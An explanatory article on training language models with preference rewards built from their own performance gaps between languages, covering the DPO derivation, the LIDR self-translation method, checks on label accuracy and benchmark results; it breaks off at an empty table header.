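# Training language models on rewards drawn from their own behaviour in different languages

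## Preference labels, training on pairs, and why one model differs between languages

Large language models usually answer better in some languages than in others. A model's dominant language is the one in which it performs best, usually English, and the language gap is the difference in quality between its responses to the same request in different languages. Developers normally improve a model's responses by asking people which of two responses they prefer and training on their choices, but most available comparisons are of English text. In recent years, researchers have tried to address this by building the training reward from the model's own behaviour in different languages, so that people don't have to judge responses in each language.

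Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), responds much better in English than in Russian. In *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave it the same 100 instructions in seven languages and had OpenAI's GPT-4 grade the responses from 0 to 10. The English responses averaged 9.60 and the Russian ones 2.21. When GPT-4o graded the same responses, English scored 9.68 and Russian 4.51, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on which model does the grading. The Russian scores were low partly because Llama sometimes answered Russian requests in another language, which researchers call an off-target response.

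A developer who wanted to improve a model's Russian responses would normally pay Russian speakers to compare them. A developer without these comparisons or the money to buy them needs a substitute that does the same job in training.

### What a preference label is, and who has them

A human preference label records which of two responses a person liked better. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes how a website run by the French government collects these labels. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of them. The site reveals which models they were only after the vote. The vote yields a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers collect votes in large part because comparing two responses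 is often easier than writing a good one.

With government backing, compar:IA took sixteen months and over 300,000 visitors to gather more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. About 89% of its data was in French, but the licence terms bar developers from training on responses from proprietary models and some open ones.

Few languages have anything like it. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examined the open datasets that developers use for preference training and found most of them 96–99% English. The exception, TuluDPO, had about 12% of its samples in other languages, mainly French and German. Russian has more data than most. *mR3* (2025) reports that a release of 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site that works much like compar:IA, was 52% English, 10% Polish, 7% Russian and 5% Chinese, which would make roughly 10,000 Russian votes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues,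 2025) released over 40,000 human-annotated samples, but they are spread across 13 languages. *CAPO* (2025) lists four projects that built multilingual preference sets and reports that none had released its data.

There is plenty of Russian text but a shortage of prepared data, and preference labels are among the most expensive kinds of data to prepare. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), Russian accounts for 6.5% of the pages in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web, but only 0.5% of the data on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets (excluding collections that mix languages).

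### From labels to a reward

A label covers one pair of responses, and training needs something that extends to responses nobody has compared. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and that the probability of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ is

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

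Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of using this formula, developers first train a separate reward model, adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This works, but it requires training several models and generating new text throughout. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can skip the separate reward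 model. Most work on cross-language rewards builds on its method, DPO.

### DPO, step by step

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x. Write π_ref(y|x) for the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that serves as the point of comparison. RLHF looks for the π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the trained model for drifting from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses that the trained model produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. Without the penalty, training can lead the model to produce odd text on which the reward is no longer accurate, or to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

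This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Some algebra then turns the quantity to be maximised into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). Training can't change the first part. The KL term is never negative, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_r. So π_r is the best possible model: the reference model, with every response made more or less likely according to its reward.

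On its own the solution is not much use, because computing Z(x) means summing over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The troublesome Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards. It cancels. With π in place of π_r, the loss on one pair, with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, is

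loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Training lowers this number. The quantity that appears twice in it is the implicit reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

The score measures how much more likely the trained model is to produce a response than the reference model is. Any model trained this way can therefore be used to score responses, as long as its reference model is also available.

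Take one pair of Russian responses, with β = 0.1 and invented log-probabilities. (A response's log-probability is the sum over all its word pieces, so large negative numbers are normal.)

| Response | log π_ref | log π | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −150 | −140 | +10 | +1.0 |
| Rejected | −130 | −137 | −7 | −0.7 |

Before training, π and π_ref are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. After training, the rewards differ by 1.7, which gives the chosen response a σ(1.7) = 85% probability of being preferred and lowers the loss to 0.17.

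The rejected response is still about 20 times more likely than the chosen one (log-probabilities of −137 and −140). The implicit reward measures how far a response's probability has moved from the reference model's, not its raw probability. The loss would be the same if both responses had become less likely, say −155 for the chosen and −152 for the rejected, because the rewards would still differ by 1.7.

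DPO also weights each pair in proportion to σ(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w)), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.15 once our pair has reached the state in the table. As the model learns to rank a pair in the labelled order, that pair gradually stops affecting training. But a wrongly labelled pair gets more weight the more firmly the model ranks it correctly, so the effect of bad labels does not simply fade.

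The loss does not depend on who chose the preferred response, y_w. A Russian speaker, another model (AI feedback), or the model being trained (self-rewarding) could choose it. A rule about languages would also work if it picked the better response often enough. Whether it can do so depends on why the model differs between languages.

### Why the same model is worse in Russian

The obvious cause is training data. About 90% of the documents used to train Llama 2 were in English, compared with about 40% of Common Crawl. Most developers don't publish such figures, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated them by having each open model write 100,000 sequences from an empty prompt and running a language identifier over the results. For Llama 2, whose real mix is public, the estimated ranking of languages agreed fairly well with the true one (rank correlations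 of 0.77 and 0.80). The estimated share of English was much higher for the models examined than for the web. Models can still do worse in Russian than in English, although Russian is the second most common language in Common Crawl. On translated grade-school maths problems, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 95.6% in English and 86.4% in Russian, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 78.8% and 62.4%.

Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, wrote the same 100 maths problem templates in 15 languages and fitted one statistical model to the results of many open models, to weigh several causes together. Of the language features, the amount of web text mattered most. An increase of one standard deviation raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.77, which would lift a 50% success rate to about 68%. Grammatical distance from English had a smaller effect (−0.25), which is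 hard to separate from the effect of how efficiently a model splits the language into word pieces. By these estimates, a model with 32 billion parameters working in Marathi performs like one with 10 billion working in English. Larger models, and models that reason before answering, lose less in languages with little text, but neither size nor reasoning helped much in languages far from English.

Having little training data in a language can impair how a model reads a request or how it writes the answer. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested these separately in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, mostly in English even when the question is in Swahili. When the researchers inserted a correct English version of the question at the start of Qwen3-4B's working, accuracy on the easier Swahili maths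 problems rose from 29.3% to 88.0%. It rose only to 31.7% when they instead took the answer straight from the working, so that faults in the final Swahili response no longer counted.

For these models, most of the trouble lies in understanding the prompt. I would not assume this holds for all requests, because a maths answer is a number, and a model that reasons in English writes very little Swahili.

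A model has many more chances to go wrong in a letter or a long explanation. Enevoldsen and colleagues, whose models did not all reason before answering, found that the gap between languages widened over the steps of a problem. The effect of a language's web text was 0.32 on picking out the right numbers, 0.45 on the intermediate calculations and 0.77 on the final answer. Some of this increase is probably due to early mistakes carrying forward. But even the simple instruction to put the answer in a box was followed 94.5% of the time in German and 77.1% in Marathi.

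A model's probabilities can also reflect more knowledge of a language than its answers do. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) calls this the inarticulate gap. For Llama 3 models, accuracy measured from probabilities was 0.219 higher than accuracy measured by asking the model directly, while for Google's Gemma 4 it was 0.062 lower. This matters when choosing a reward, because an implicit reward is computed directly from probabilities, while a model acting as judge has to answer a question.

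These general causes explain differences between languages much better than they explain how a particular model does in each language. In the analysis by Enevoldsen and colleagues, language features explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. Apertus-70B, an open multilingual model, solved 23% of the problems in English, although the prediction based on its size and the language was 75%. A developer who assumed that English was its dominant language could have trained it on the worse responses.

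Anthropic found that its Claude models' responses express warmth most in Arabic and Hindi and rigour most in English and Russian. These differences aren't shortfalls, but a reward that treats English as the standard could remove them along with the real mistakes.

### How large the gap is now

The gap between languages has nearly vanished in the strongest models, at least on exams. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page, gives scores on a translated multiple-choice test of general knowledge as a share of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 99.8% in Spanish, 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. The smaller Haiku 5.5 scores 98.1%, 94.0% and 87.0%. An earlier version of the page put Yoruba between 52.7% and 80.3%, depending on the model, but it used a different test, so some of the rise may not be progress. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmark multilingüe de modelos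 de IA* gives the somewhat older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 95 in English and 93 on average across languages.

However, a test can't show much of a gap between languages if a model gets nearly everything right in all of them. In *XLGoBench*, Jain, Jyothi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using puzzles of adjustable difficulty, such as working out a merchant's final wealth after hundreds of jumbled transactions. They tested four models in English and six other languages. Every model solved the easy puzzles perfectly in every language, and accuracy collapsed on the very hard ones. In between, accuracy generally fell more slowly in English, and all four models showed clear gaps between languages, with the worst results in Tamil and Telugu. But GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did better in Chinese than in English on one of the puzzles.

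Researchers have tried most cross-language rewards on much smaller open models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and there nobody needs special puzzles to find the gap. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, report these accuracies on a general-knowledge exam that human translators had put into 14 languages:

| Model | English (%) | Other languages (%) | Gap (points) |
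|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.5 | 58.1 | 14.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 57.3 | 45.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.6 | 67.3 | 9.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | 70.1 | 62.3 | 7.8 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 59.8 | 52.9 | 6.9 |

The reward is built from the gap between a model's performance in different languages, so results from models like these may not carry over to one like Fable 5.2, whose Spanish score is within 0.2% of its English score.

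### What can stand in for the missing labels

The developer with no Russian labels can still get a training signal from three sources. One is the language a response came from. Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding (LIDR), which Yang and colleagues introduced with the Llama measurements above, uses the model's dominant language as the preferred source. The model translates its own English response into Russian, and the translation is labelled as the chosen response over the one the model wrote directly in Russian.

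Another is a score learned in English. After a model has been trained with DPO on English preferences, its implicit reward can also score Russian responses. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this method, which they call ICR, in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*. It still needs preference labels, but only in English, where they already exist.

The remaining signal is agreement between languages. If a model answers a question differently in English and Russian, at least one answer is usually wrong, and Liu and colleagues train models to make the two answers match. This does not require English to be the better language, but matching answers can both be wrong.

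## Checking that a model's language gap can carry a reward

LIDR labels a response as chosen because of the language it came from. Nobody reads the response first, so the labels are right only as often as the model answers better in that language. A developer can measure this rate before training, using a few hundred prompts, the model's responses to them, its translations of those responses and a judge.

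### The orderings behind the labels

Take one request in English and in Russian, and call the model's direct responses y_en and y_ru. An arrow stands for self-translation, in which the model translates its own response, so y_en→ru is the English response in the model's Russian. With ≻ for "is better than", Yang and colleagues assume that

y_en ≻ y_ru

y_en→ru ≻ y_ru

y_en ≻ y_ru→en

In words, the model answers better in English than in Russian. Its English response is still better than its Russian one after translation into Russian, and the original English response is also better than the Russian response translated into English. LIDR's Russian pairs rely on the second ordering. The third allows English pairs too, with y_en as the chosen response and y_ru→en as the rejected one.

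A model's English response can be better than its Russian one and still be worse after translation into Russian. Suppose a judge would give the English response 9 and the Russian one 8.5, and translation lowers the score by a point. The translated response then scores 8, so a label that prefers it to the Russian response is wrong. The gap has to be larger than the loss from translation, so a model that is nearly as good in Russian as in English can easily fail this check.

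In English pairs, the translation is the rejected response, so a clumsy translation makes the label more likely to be right. But a model with equally good content in both languages would pass the check if its translations read badly, and training would then teach it to avoid translated-sounding text instead of weak answers.

### What the tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct found

Yang and colleagues checked all three orderings on the 100 prompts used for the English and Russian grades in the previous section. GPT-4 graded the direct responses and then the self-translated ones. It also compared the two responses in each of 100 preference pairs per language. Reward accuracy is the share of these pairs in which GPT-4's choice matches the label. The intervals in the last column follow from the sample size.

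| Language | Direct response (GPT-4) | Direct response (GPT-4o) | Self-translated response (GPT-4) | Reward accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.60 | 9.68 | 8.03 | 0.72 | 0.63–0.81 |
| Spanish | 8.34 | 8.99 | 9.32 | 0.57 | 0.47–0.67 |
| Italian | 6.66 | 7.65 | 8.72 | 0.57 | 0.47–0.67 |
| French | 6.43 | 7.64 | 9.17 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.70 |
| German | 4.69 | 6.40 | 8.96 | 0.70 | 0.61–0.79 |
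| Russian | 2.21 | 4.51 | 7.75 | 0.74 | 0.65–0.83 |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 2.97 | 7.89 | 0.79 | 0.71–0.87 |

The self-translated responses started out in English, except in the English row, where they started out in one of the other languages.

Every ordering held on average. The English responses lost 0.28 points when translated into Spanish and 1.85 when translated into Russian, but they still scored higher than the direct responses in both languages. GPT-4o gave the weak languages higher scores, but it ranked the seven languages in the same order.

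Grades in different languages are hard to compare because a judge may be stricter in French than in English. The translation tests avoid this problem because they compare each translated response with a direct response in the same language. They are therefore better evidence than the grades, and they also match the pairs that training will use.

### How many pairs are enough

A reward accuracy of 0.57 in Spanish means that GPT-4 agreed with 57 labels out of 100. The standard error of a share p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), so here it is √(0.57 × 0.43/100), or about 0.05. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.47 to 0.67. This includes 0.5, the accuracy expected by chance, so the test can't rule out that the Spanish labels are random. The same is true of Italian. The interval for French is just above 0.5, and those for German, Russian and Japanese are well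 above it.

If the true figure in Spanish is 0.57, a developer needs about 400 pairs to have an 80% chance of telling it apart from 0.5. A developer could afford to pay Spanish speakers to judge that many, which would avoid relying on a model whose judgement may vary by language. The judges should record draws separately, because the calculation above counts the other 43 in every 100 pairs as losses. If half of those were really draws, the labels are a good deal better than the 0.57 figure implies.

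Even if 0.57 is exact, it is a weak signal. In every 100 pairs, 43 wrong labels cancel out 43 of the 57 right ones, leaving a net 14 that train the model in the right direction. For Russian, at 0.74, the net is 48.

### Better answers, or just the right language?

Llama's off-target responses, which affected Japanese as well as Russian, complicate these results. In both prompts that Yang and colleagues gave to GPT-4, the first rule for a good answer is that it should be in the requested language, so an excellent English reply to a Japanese request could score close to zero. Some of the reward in these languages may reflect only whether the model answered in the requested language.

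The English row of the table suggests that this was a large part of it. The direct responses in the six other languages averaged 4.85, but a random selection of them averaged 8.03 after the model translated them into English. Translation doesn't fix bad advice, but it does fix an English reply to a Japanese request, because the request is then in English too. By this estimate, only about 1.6 points of the 4.7-point gap came from the content. The estimate is rough, because translation can improve a response and GPT-4 may score English text more leniently.

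The reward accuracies fit this reading. Suppose every response either works and scores 9.6 or fails and scores 0, and that the judge picks at random between two working responses and names no winner when both fail. The average grades then determine how often each kind of response fails. Given those failure rates, the translated response should win 55% of comparisons in Spanish (57% measured), 59% in Italian (57%), 64% in French (60%), 71% in German (70%), 71% in Russian (74%) and 79% in Japanese (79%).

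This doesn't prove that working responses were equally good in every language, and a response can fail for reasons other than its language. But the non-English results can't rule out equal quality. For the English pairs, the same assumptions predict 58%, well below the measured 72%, so the direct responses in those pairs seem to have been better than the translated ones.

Yang and colleagues left Japanese out of training, yet reward accuracy in Japanese dropped sharply after the first round. They attribute the drop to the model having learned to answer in the right language, which carried over to Japanese and removed the comparisons that were easiest to judge correctly.

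Wrong-language answers explain only part of the gap, though. When the prompt for a set of maths problems told the same model which language to use, it strayed from that language in only 7.6% of its Russian answers and 1.2% of its Spanish ones. It solved 70.0% of the problems in English, but only 48.8% in Russian and 45.6% in Spanish.

Models also show this kind of gap on open-ended questions. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) gave five open models 20 requests for advice, on subjects such as sleep and investing, in six languages. They told each model which language to answer in, and their grading rules did not mention the choice of language. All five models did best in English, and their answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse. English answers translated into Hindi also scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English. An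 outside system did the translating, so this result is only weak evidence about self-translation.

Two of the five models, Sarvam-m and Magistral, come from the same base model. Sarvam-m was better in English and Hindi than in the other languages, while Magistral was better in English, Chinese and Portuguese. A developer therefore can't rely on results from a related model and has to run the checks on the one that will be trained.

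### Filtering on language first

The developer can easily separate the two signals with a language identifier, a small program that guesses what language a text is in. The developer runs it on both responses in every pair, sets aside each pair in which either response is in the wrong language, and recomputes the reward accuracy on the rest.

Imagine 100 Russian pairs with an overall reward accuracy of 0.74. In 40 of them the direct response is in English, and the translated response wins every time. It wins 34 of the other 60, so the filtered reward accuracy is 34/60, or 0.57, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.69. The apparent signal about quality came mostly from the language of the responses, and the filtered accuracy is indistinguishable from chance because its interval includes 0.5. Filtering also shrinks the sample, so the developer should start with more pairs than the final calculation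 needs.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *ExpLang* how much this can matter. They tried to make Qwen3-4B do its working on competition maths problems in 12 languages other than English, and it used the required language 73.3% of the time. Its accuracy was 54.2% when answers worked out in the wrong language counted as errors, about 25 points below its 79.4% in English. Among the answers that used the required language, accuracy was 73.8%, less than 6 points below English.

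Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. In the same test, Qwen3-32B kept to the required language only 66.9% of the time. *LinguaMap* (2026) likewise found that this model solved tasks well in most languages but often failed to keep to the required language when a prompt mixed languages.

Answering in the right language is worth teaching, but a language identifier can reward it directly, without translation or the assumption that English responses are better. If filtering removes most of the signal, the model needs this simpler reward first.

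### Which language should count as dominant

Yang and colleagues chose English for Llama 3 based on Meta's technical report, and the grades supported that choice. The choice was less obvious for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which they also trained. It scored 8.39 in Chinese and 8.35 in English on a set of multi-turn conversations graded out of 10, but they still used English.

The language a model does best in tends to reflect its training data. Takase and Honda had models work through maths problems in different languages and found that two Qwen models did at least as well working in Chinese as in English. LLM-jp, a Japanese model, did best working in Japanese. So the direct-quality check should include every language that could plausibly score highest, and the developer should retest the top-scoring language on fresh prompts, because the best of several noisy scores is usually slightly too high.

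Even a model that does best in English overall does better in another language on some questions. *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of around 70 billion parameters on hard science questions that people had translated into 17 languages. A single attempt was right about 45% of the time. With one attempt in each language, at least one of the 17 answers was right for about 90% of the questions.

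Most of that improvement comes from having 17 tries rather than from knowledge held in other languages. Seventeen attempts in English came within about eight points of the multilingual result. Some of those eight points may be luck, since the questions are multiple-choice and more varied guesses will hit the right option more often. On the easiest questions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 57.1% in Spanish and 47.6% in English, but every score at that level is a multiple of 1/21, so Spanish led by two questions.

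It was also hard to tell which language had the right answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, a majority vote over four randomly chosen languages was right 51.7% of the time, compared with 53.6% for four attempts in English. Models judging the answers favoured particular languages whether or not the answer was correct. Llama-3.1-70B picked 38.2% of the wrong French answers but 10.8% of the correct Swahili ones.

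Choosing a language by the kind of question is more promising. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected over 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages and had GPT-5.5 translate each of them into English. They separated questions with the same answer everywhere, such as physics problems, from questions about local knowledge that appears mainly in local sources, such as folk practices. These are the accuracies for four of their models:

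| Model | Universal, original language (%) | Universal, English (%) | Local, original language (%) | Local, English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 37.5 | 53.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 69.7 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 70.9 | 72.1 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 |

The two 8-billion-parameter models, the size most of this research uses, did better in English on both kinds of question. The advantage of English was much smaller on local questions. For Qwen3-8B it was 3.2 points, which translation errors could easily eliminate. The stronger models did better on local questions in the original language.

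Machine translation probably made the English versions somewhat worse, since GPT-5.5 did better in the original language even on universal questions, where the language shouldn't help. This makes the small models' lead in English more convincing.

Other tests had similar results. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) found that no model did better in the local language on questions unrelated to culture, for any of 13 languages. *CulturALL* (2026) found that translating prompts into English lowered accuracy on tasks set in a particular culture by about 8 points, to 36.4%.

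This affects which prompts to test. Yang and colleagues used general instructions translated from English, which suit a model that is strongest in English. Russian users also ask about Russian tax forms and school exams, and a developer whose training prompts include such requests should test those requests separately.

### Letting training choose the language

Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, avoid naming a dominant language in advance. Their method, LRPO, builds on a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. In LRPO, the responses in a group can be in different languages. Some stay in the language of the question, and a component called the router picks languages for the others. For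 a question x, it picks language ℓ with probability

p(ℓ | x) ∝ exp[(A(t, ℓ) + B(g, ℓ)) / τ]

A(t, ℓ) is a running score for how well language ℓ has done on topic t, such as reasoning or translation. B(g, ℓ) is the same for questions about region g, and it drops out when a question concerns no region. Every so often, the router moves each score towards the average reward r̄ that responses in that language have recently earned:

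A(t, ℓ) ← (1 − α) · A(t, ℓ) + α · r̄

The constant α sets the speed of the change. The temperature τ starts at 1 and falls to 0.3, so the router selects many languages early on and later concentrates on the ones that have done well. Every language keeps a small chance of being selected.

Guo and colleagues trained on 4,885 examples in 14 languages, only 107 of them in Russian, from two datasets that native speakers had annotated. The rewards are based on a separate model's scores for how close each response is in meaning to a reference answer. The raw scores are not comparable across languages, because a Korean response can outscore a better Chinese one when the reference is Korean. LRPO therefore corrects each score by the typical similarity of equivalent texts in the two languages concerned. A response in the wrong language gets zero.

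So LRPO can identify which language to learn from only where somebody has already supplied a good answer.

Its results also suggest that English is a reasonable default for small models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, training only in the language of each question gave an average of 30.42 across five benchmarks. A fixed mix of 75% English and 25% the question's language gave 31.89, and the learned router gave 32.15, so most of the benefit came from adding English. The router's largest advantage over the fixed mixes was on local knowledge in Chinese and Spanish, where it scored 12.36 against 11.03 for the mostly English mix, a difference of a handful of questions. The router came to favour Chinese for questions about China and, less obviously, moved towards Spanish for questions about France.

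Guo and colleagues also trained three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters with LIDR, and two of them had lower averages afterwards. Models this small may translate so badly that their English responses lose their advantage in translation. Checking a few hundred test pairs before training could have revealed this.

### The checks, and what to do when one fails

| Check | Passes if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
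| Language of the responses | A language identifier finds nearly all direct and translated responses in the required language | Name the language in the prompt or reward it directly, then run the other checks on correct-language pairs only |
| Direct quality | The proposed dominant language scores highest on prompts like those planned for training | Try another language. If none leads, there is no gap to use, but a reward for agreement between languages may still work |
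| Translation into the non-dominant language | The translated response beats the direct one, and the whole interval lies above 0.5 | If the interval includes 0.5, judge more pairs. If the translated response still doesn't win, try an outside translator, as Yang and colleagues did for Bengali, Swahili and Thai, or leave the language out |
| Translation into the dominant language | The direct response beats the translated one | Train only on pairs in the non-dominant languages |
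| Local questions | The translated response also wins on questions about the places where people speak the language | Remove these prompts, or pay speakers to label them |

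## Building preference pairs from the language gap and training on them

A model that passes these checks can produce its own training data. LIDR needs only the model and the same prompts in every training language. Yang and colleagues took 1,000 English instructions from Alpagasus, a filtered collection of general requests, and translated them into Spanish, Russian, German and French with Google Translate. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for all the remaining steps.

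### From one prompt to five pairs

For example, given a request for ways to save water at home, the model answers once in each of the five languages and translates its English answer into the other four. It then picks one of its four non-English answers at random, say the German one, and translates it into English.

This makes five preference pairs, one per language. In Russian, Spanish, German and French, the translated English answer is the chosen response and the model's direct answer is the rejected one. In English, the model's own answer is the chosen response and the translated German answer is the rejected one.

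| Step | Per prompt | For 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct responses | 5 | 5,000 |
| Translations out of English | 4 | 4,000 |
| Translations into English | 1 | 1,000 |
| Preference pairs | 5 | 5,000 |

The model writes 10,000 texts per round, and neither a person nor a model grades any of them. Training goes through the pairs once in batches of 16, which takes about 313 updates. Each additional language adds one response, one translation and one pair per prompt, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of languages.

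### The training objective

Yang and colleagues train on these pairs with the DPO loss, setting β to 0.1, and add a term for the chosen response:

loss = DPO loss − α · log π(y_w|x) / |y_w|

Here |y_w| is the length of the chosen response in tokens, and α is 1. The reference model is the model at the start of the round.

The extra term makes up for a weakness of DPO shown in the first section's worked example, where the loss was the same whether the chosen response's log-probability rose to −140 or fell to −155. If that response is 100 word pieces long, the new term adds 1.40 to the loss in the first case and 1.55 in the second, so training now favours making the chosen response more likely.

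The balance between the two parts shifts during training. At the start, DPO pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with a strength of 0.05 (β times one half), compared with 0.01 for the new term. Once the implicit rewards differ by 3, DPO's push has shrunk to about 0.005, which is weaker than the new term's. By then, LIDR is mostly supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given responses.

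After this pass, the updated model answers the same 1,000 prompts, translates its new answers and builds 5,000 new pairs. It also becomes the reference model for the next round.

### What two rounds did to Llama 3

Yang and colleagues tested the models on 805 requests per language from X-AlpacaEval, a multilingual version of a common benchmark. GPT-4 compared each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the share of these comparisons that the tested model won. The researchers also trained a copy of Llama with supervised fine-tuning alone, using its English answers translated into the other languages.

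| Model | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 24.90 | 18.08 | 7.81 | 8.65 | 14.18 | 14.72 |
| LIDR, round 1 | 30.11 | 21.82 | 18.01 | 16.87 | 17.51 | 20.86 |
| LIDR, round 2 | 34.09 | 21.21 | 19.25 | 16.02 | 20.34 | 22.18 |
| Supervised only | 21.88 | 18.98 | 15.90 | 16.68 | 18.15 | 18.32 |

Russian and German accounted for 60% of the total gain in the first round. Some of their gain probably came from the model learning to answer in the right language.

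The four non-English languages averaged 12.2% before training, 18.6% after one round and 19.2% after two. Supervised training alone raised the average to 17.4%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from imitating translated English answers, which requires no rejected responses. The comparison is imperfect because the supervised run went through its data three times at a learning rate 20 times higher.

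Rejected responses seem to matter more for English. LIDR raised English performance by 9.2 points, while supervised training lowered it by 3.0. This is important for a method that works in rounds, because the next round's chosen responses come from the English answers.

The second round added only 1.3 points to the average. English accounted for 60% of this gain, while the Spanish and German scores fell slightly. Some of the improvement also came from longer answers, and Yang and colleagues later found that, after correcting for length, the average fell in the second round.

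On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 Turbo graded out of 10, the average score rose from 6.80 to 7.51. Russian rose from 5.86 to 7.37, but English only from 8.20 to 8.30. Chinese, which is included in the average, rose from 5.64 to 6.22 although none of the training pairs were in Chinese. Scores on four multiple-choice exams stayed level or rose slightly, so the training did not damage the model's general knowledge.

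### Arithmetic with an answer key

The maths version of LIDR is not label-free, because it needs an answer key. Yang and colleagues started from the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with known answers. They kept only the problems the model had solved correctly in English, then built pairs as before. The same answer key works for every language because the answers are numbers.

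They tested on MGSM, which has 250 such problems that people translated into ten languages. These are the percentages of correct answers in the training languages:

| Model | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 70.0 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 46.8 | 46.4 | 51.5 |
| LIDR, round 1 | 71.2 | 61.6 | 60.4 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
| LIDR, round 2 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 60.8 | 63.2 |
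| Supervised only | 68.0 | 60.4 | 59.2 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 59.4 |

Supervised training again produced most of the non-English gain. The changes in English are too small to interpret, since two points amount to five problems. LIDR's clearest advantage was in five languages left out of training, including Japanese and Swahili. Across those five, it gained 16.2 points on average, compared with 4.9 for supervised training.

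The filter checks the English answer but not the Russian one, which may also be correct. If the model solves the training problems about as often as the test problems, and does at least as well in Russian on problems it can solve in English as on those it can't, then at least 49% of the Russian pairs contain two correct answers. From those pairs, the model can only learn from differences in the working or the wording.

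### Other models and languages with less text

Llama often answers in the wrong language, which makes its results hard to interpret, so Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which seldom does this, is a useful comparison. Its average win rate rose from 16.01% to 20.39% after the first round and 21.85% after the second, compared with 17.68% after supervised training. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on correcting wrong-language answers. But English gained 10.5 points over the two rounds, while the other four languages gained only 4.7 on average, an odd result for a method meant to help the weaker languages.

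Llama-2-7B-Chat started out much weaker, with win rates below 1% in Russian, German and French. With GPT-4o as the judge this time, its average win rate rose by about 1.9 points in each round, from 3.38% to 5.28% and then to 7.19%.

Yang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on English, Bengali, Swahili and Thai, using either self-translation or Google Translate. GPT-4o judged the responses here too, so the win rates can't be compared with those in the first table.

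| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
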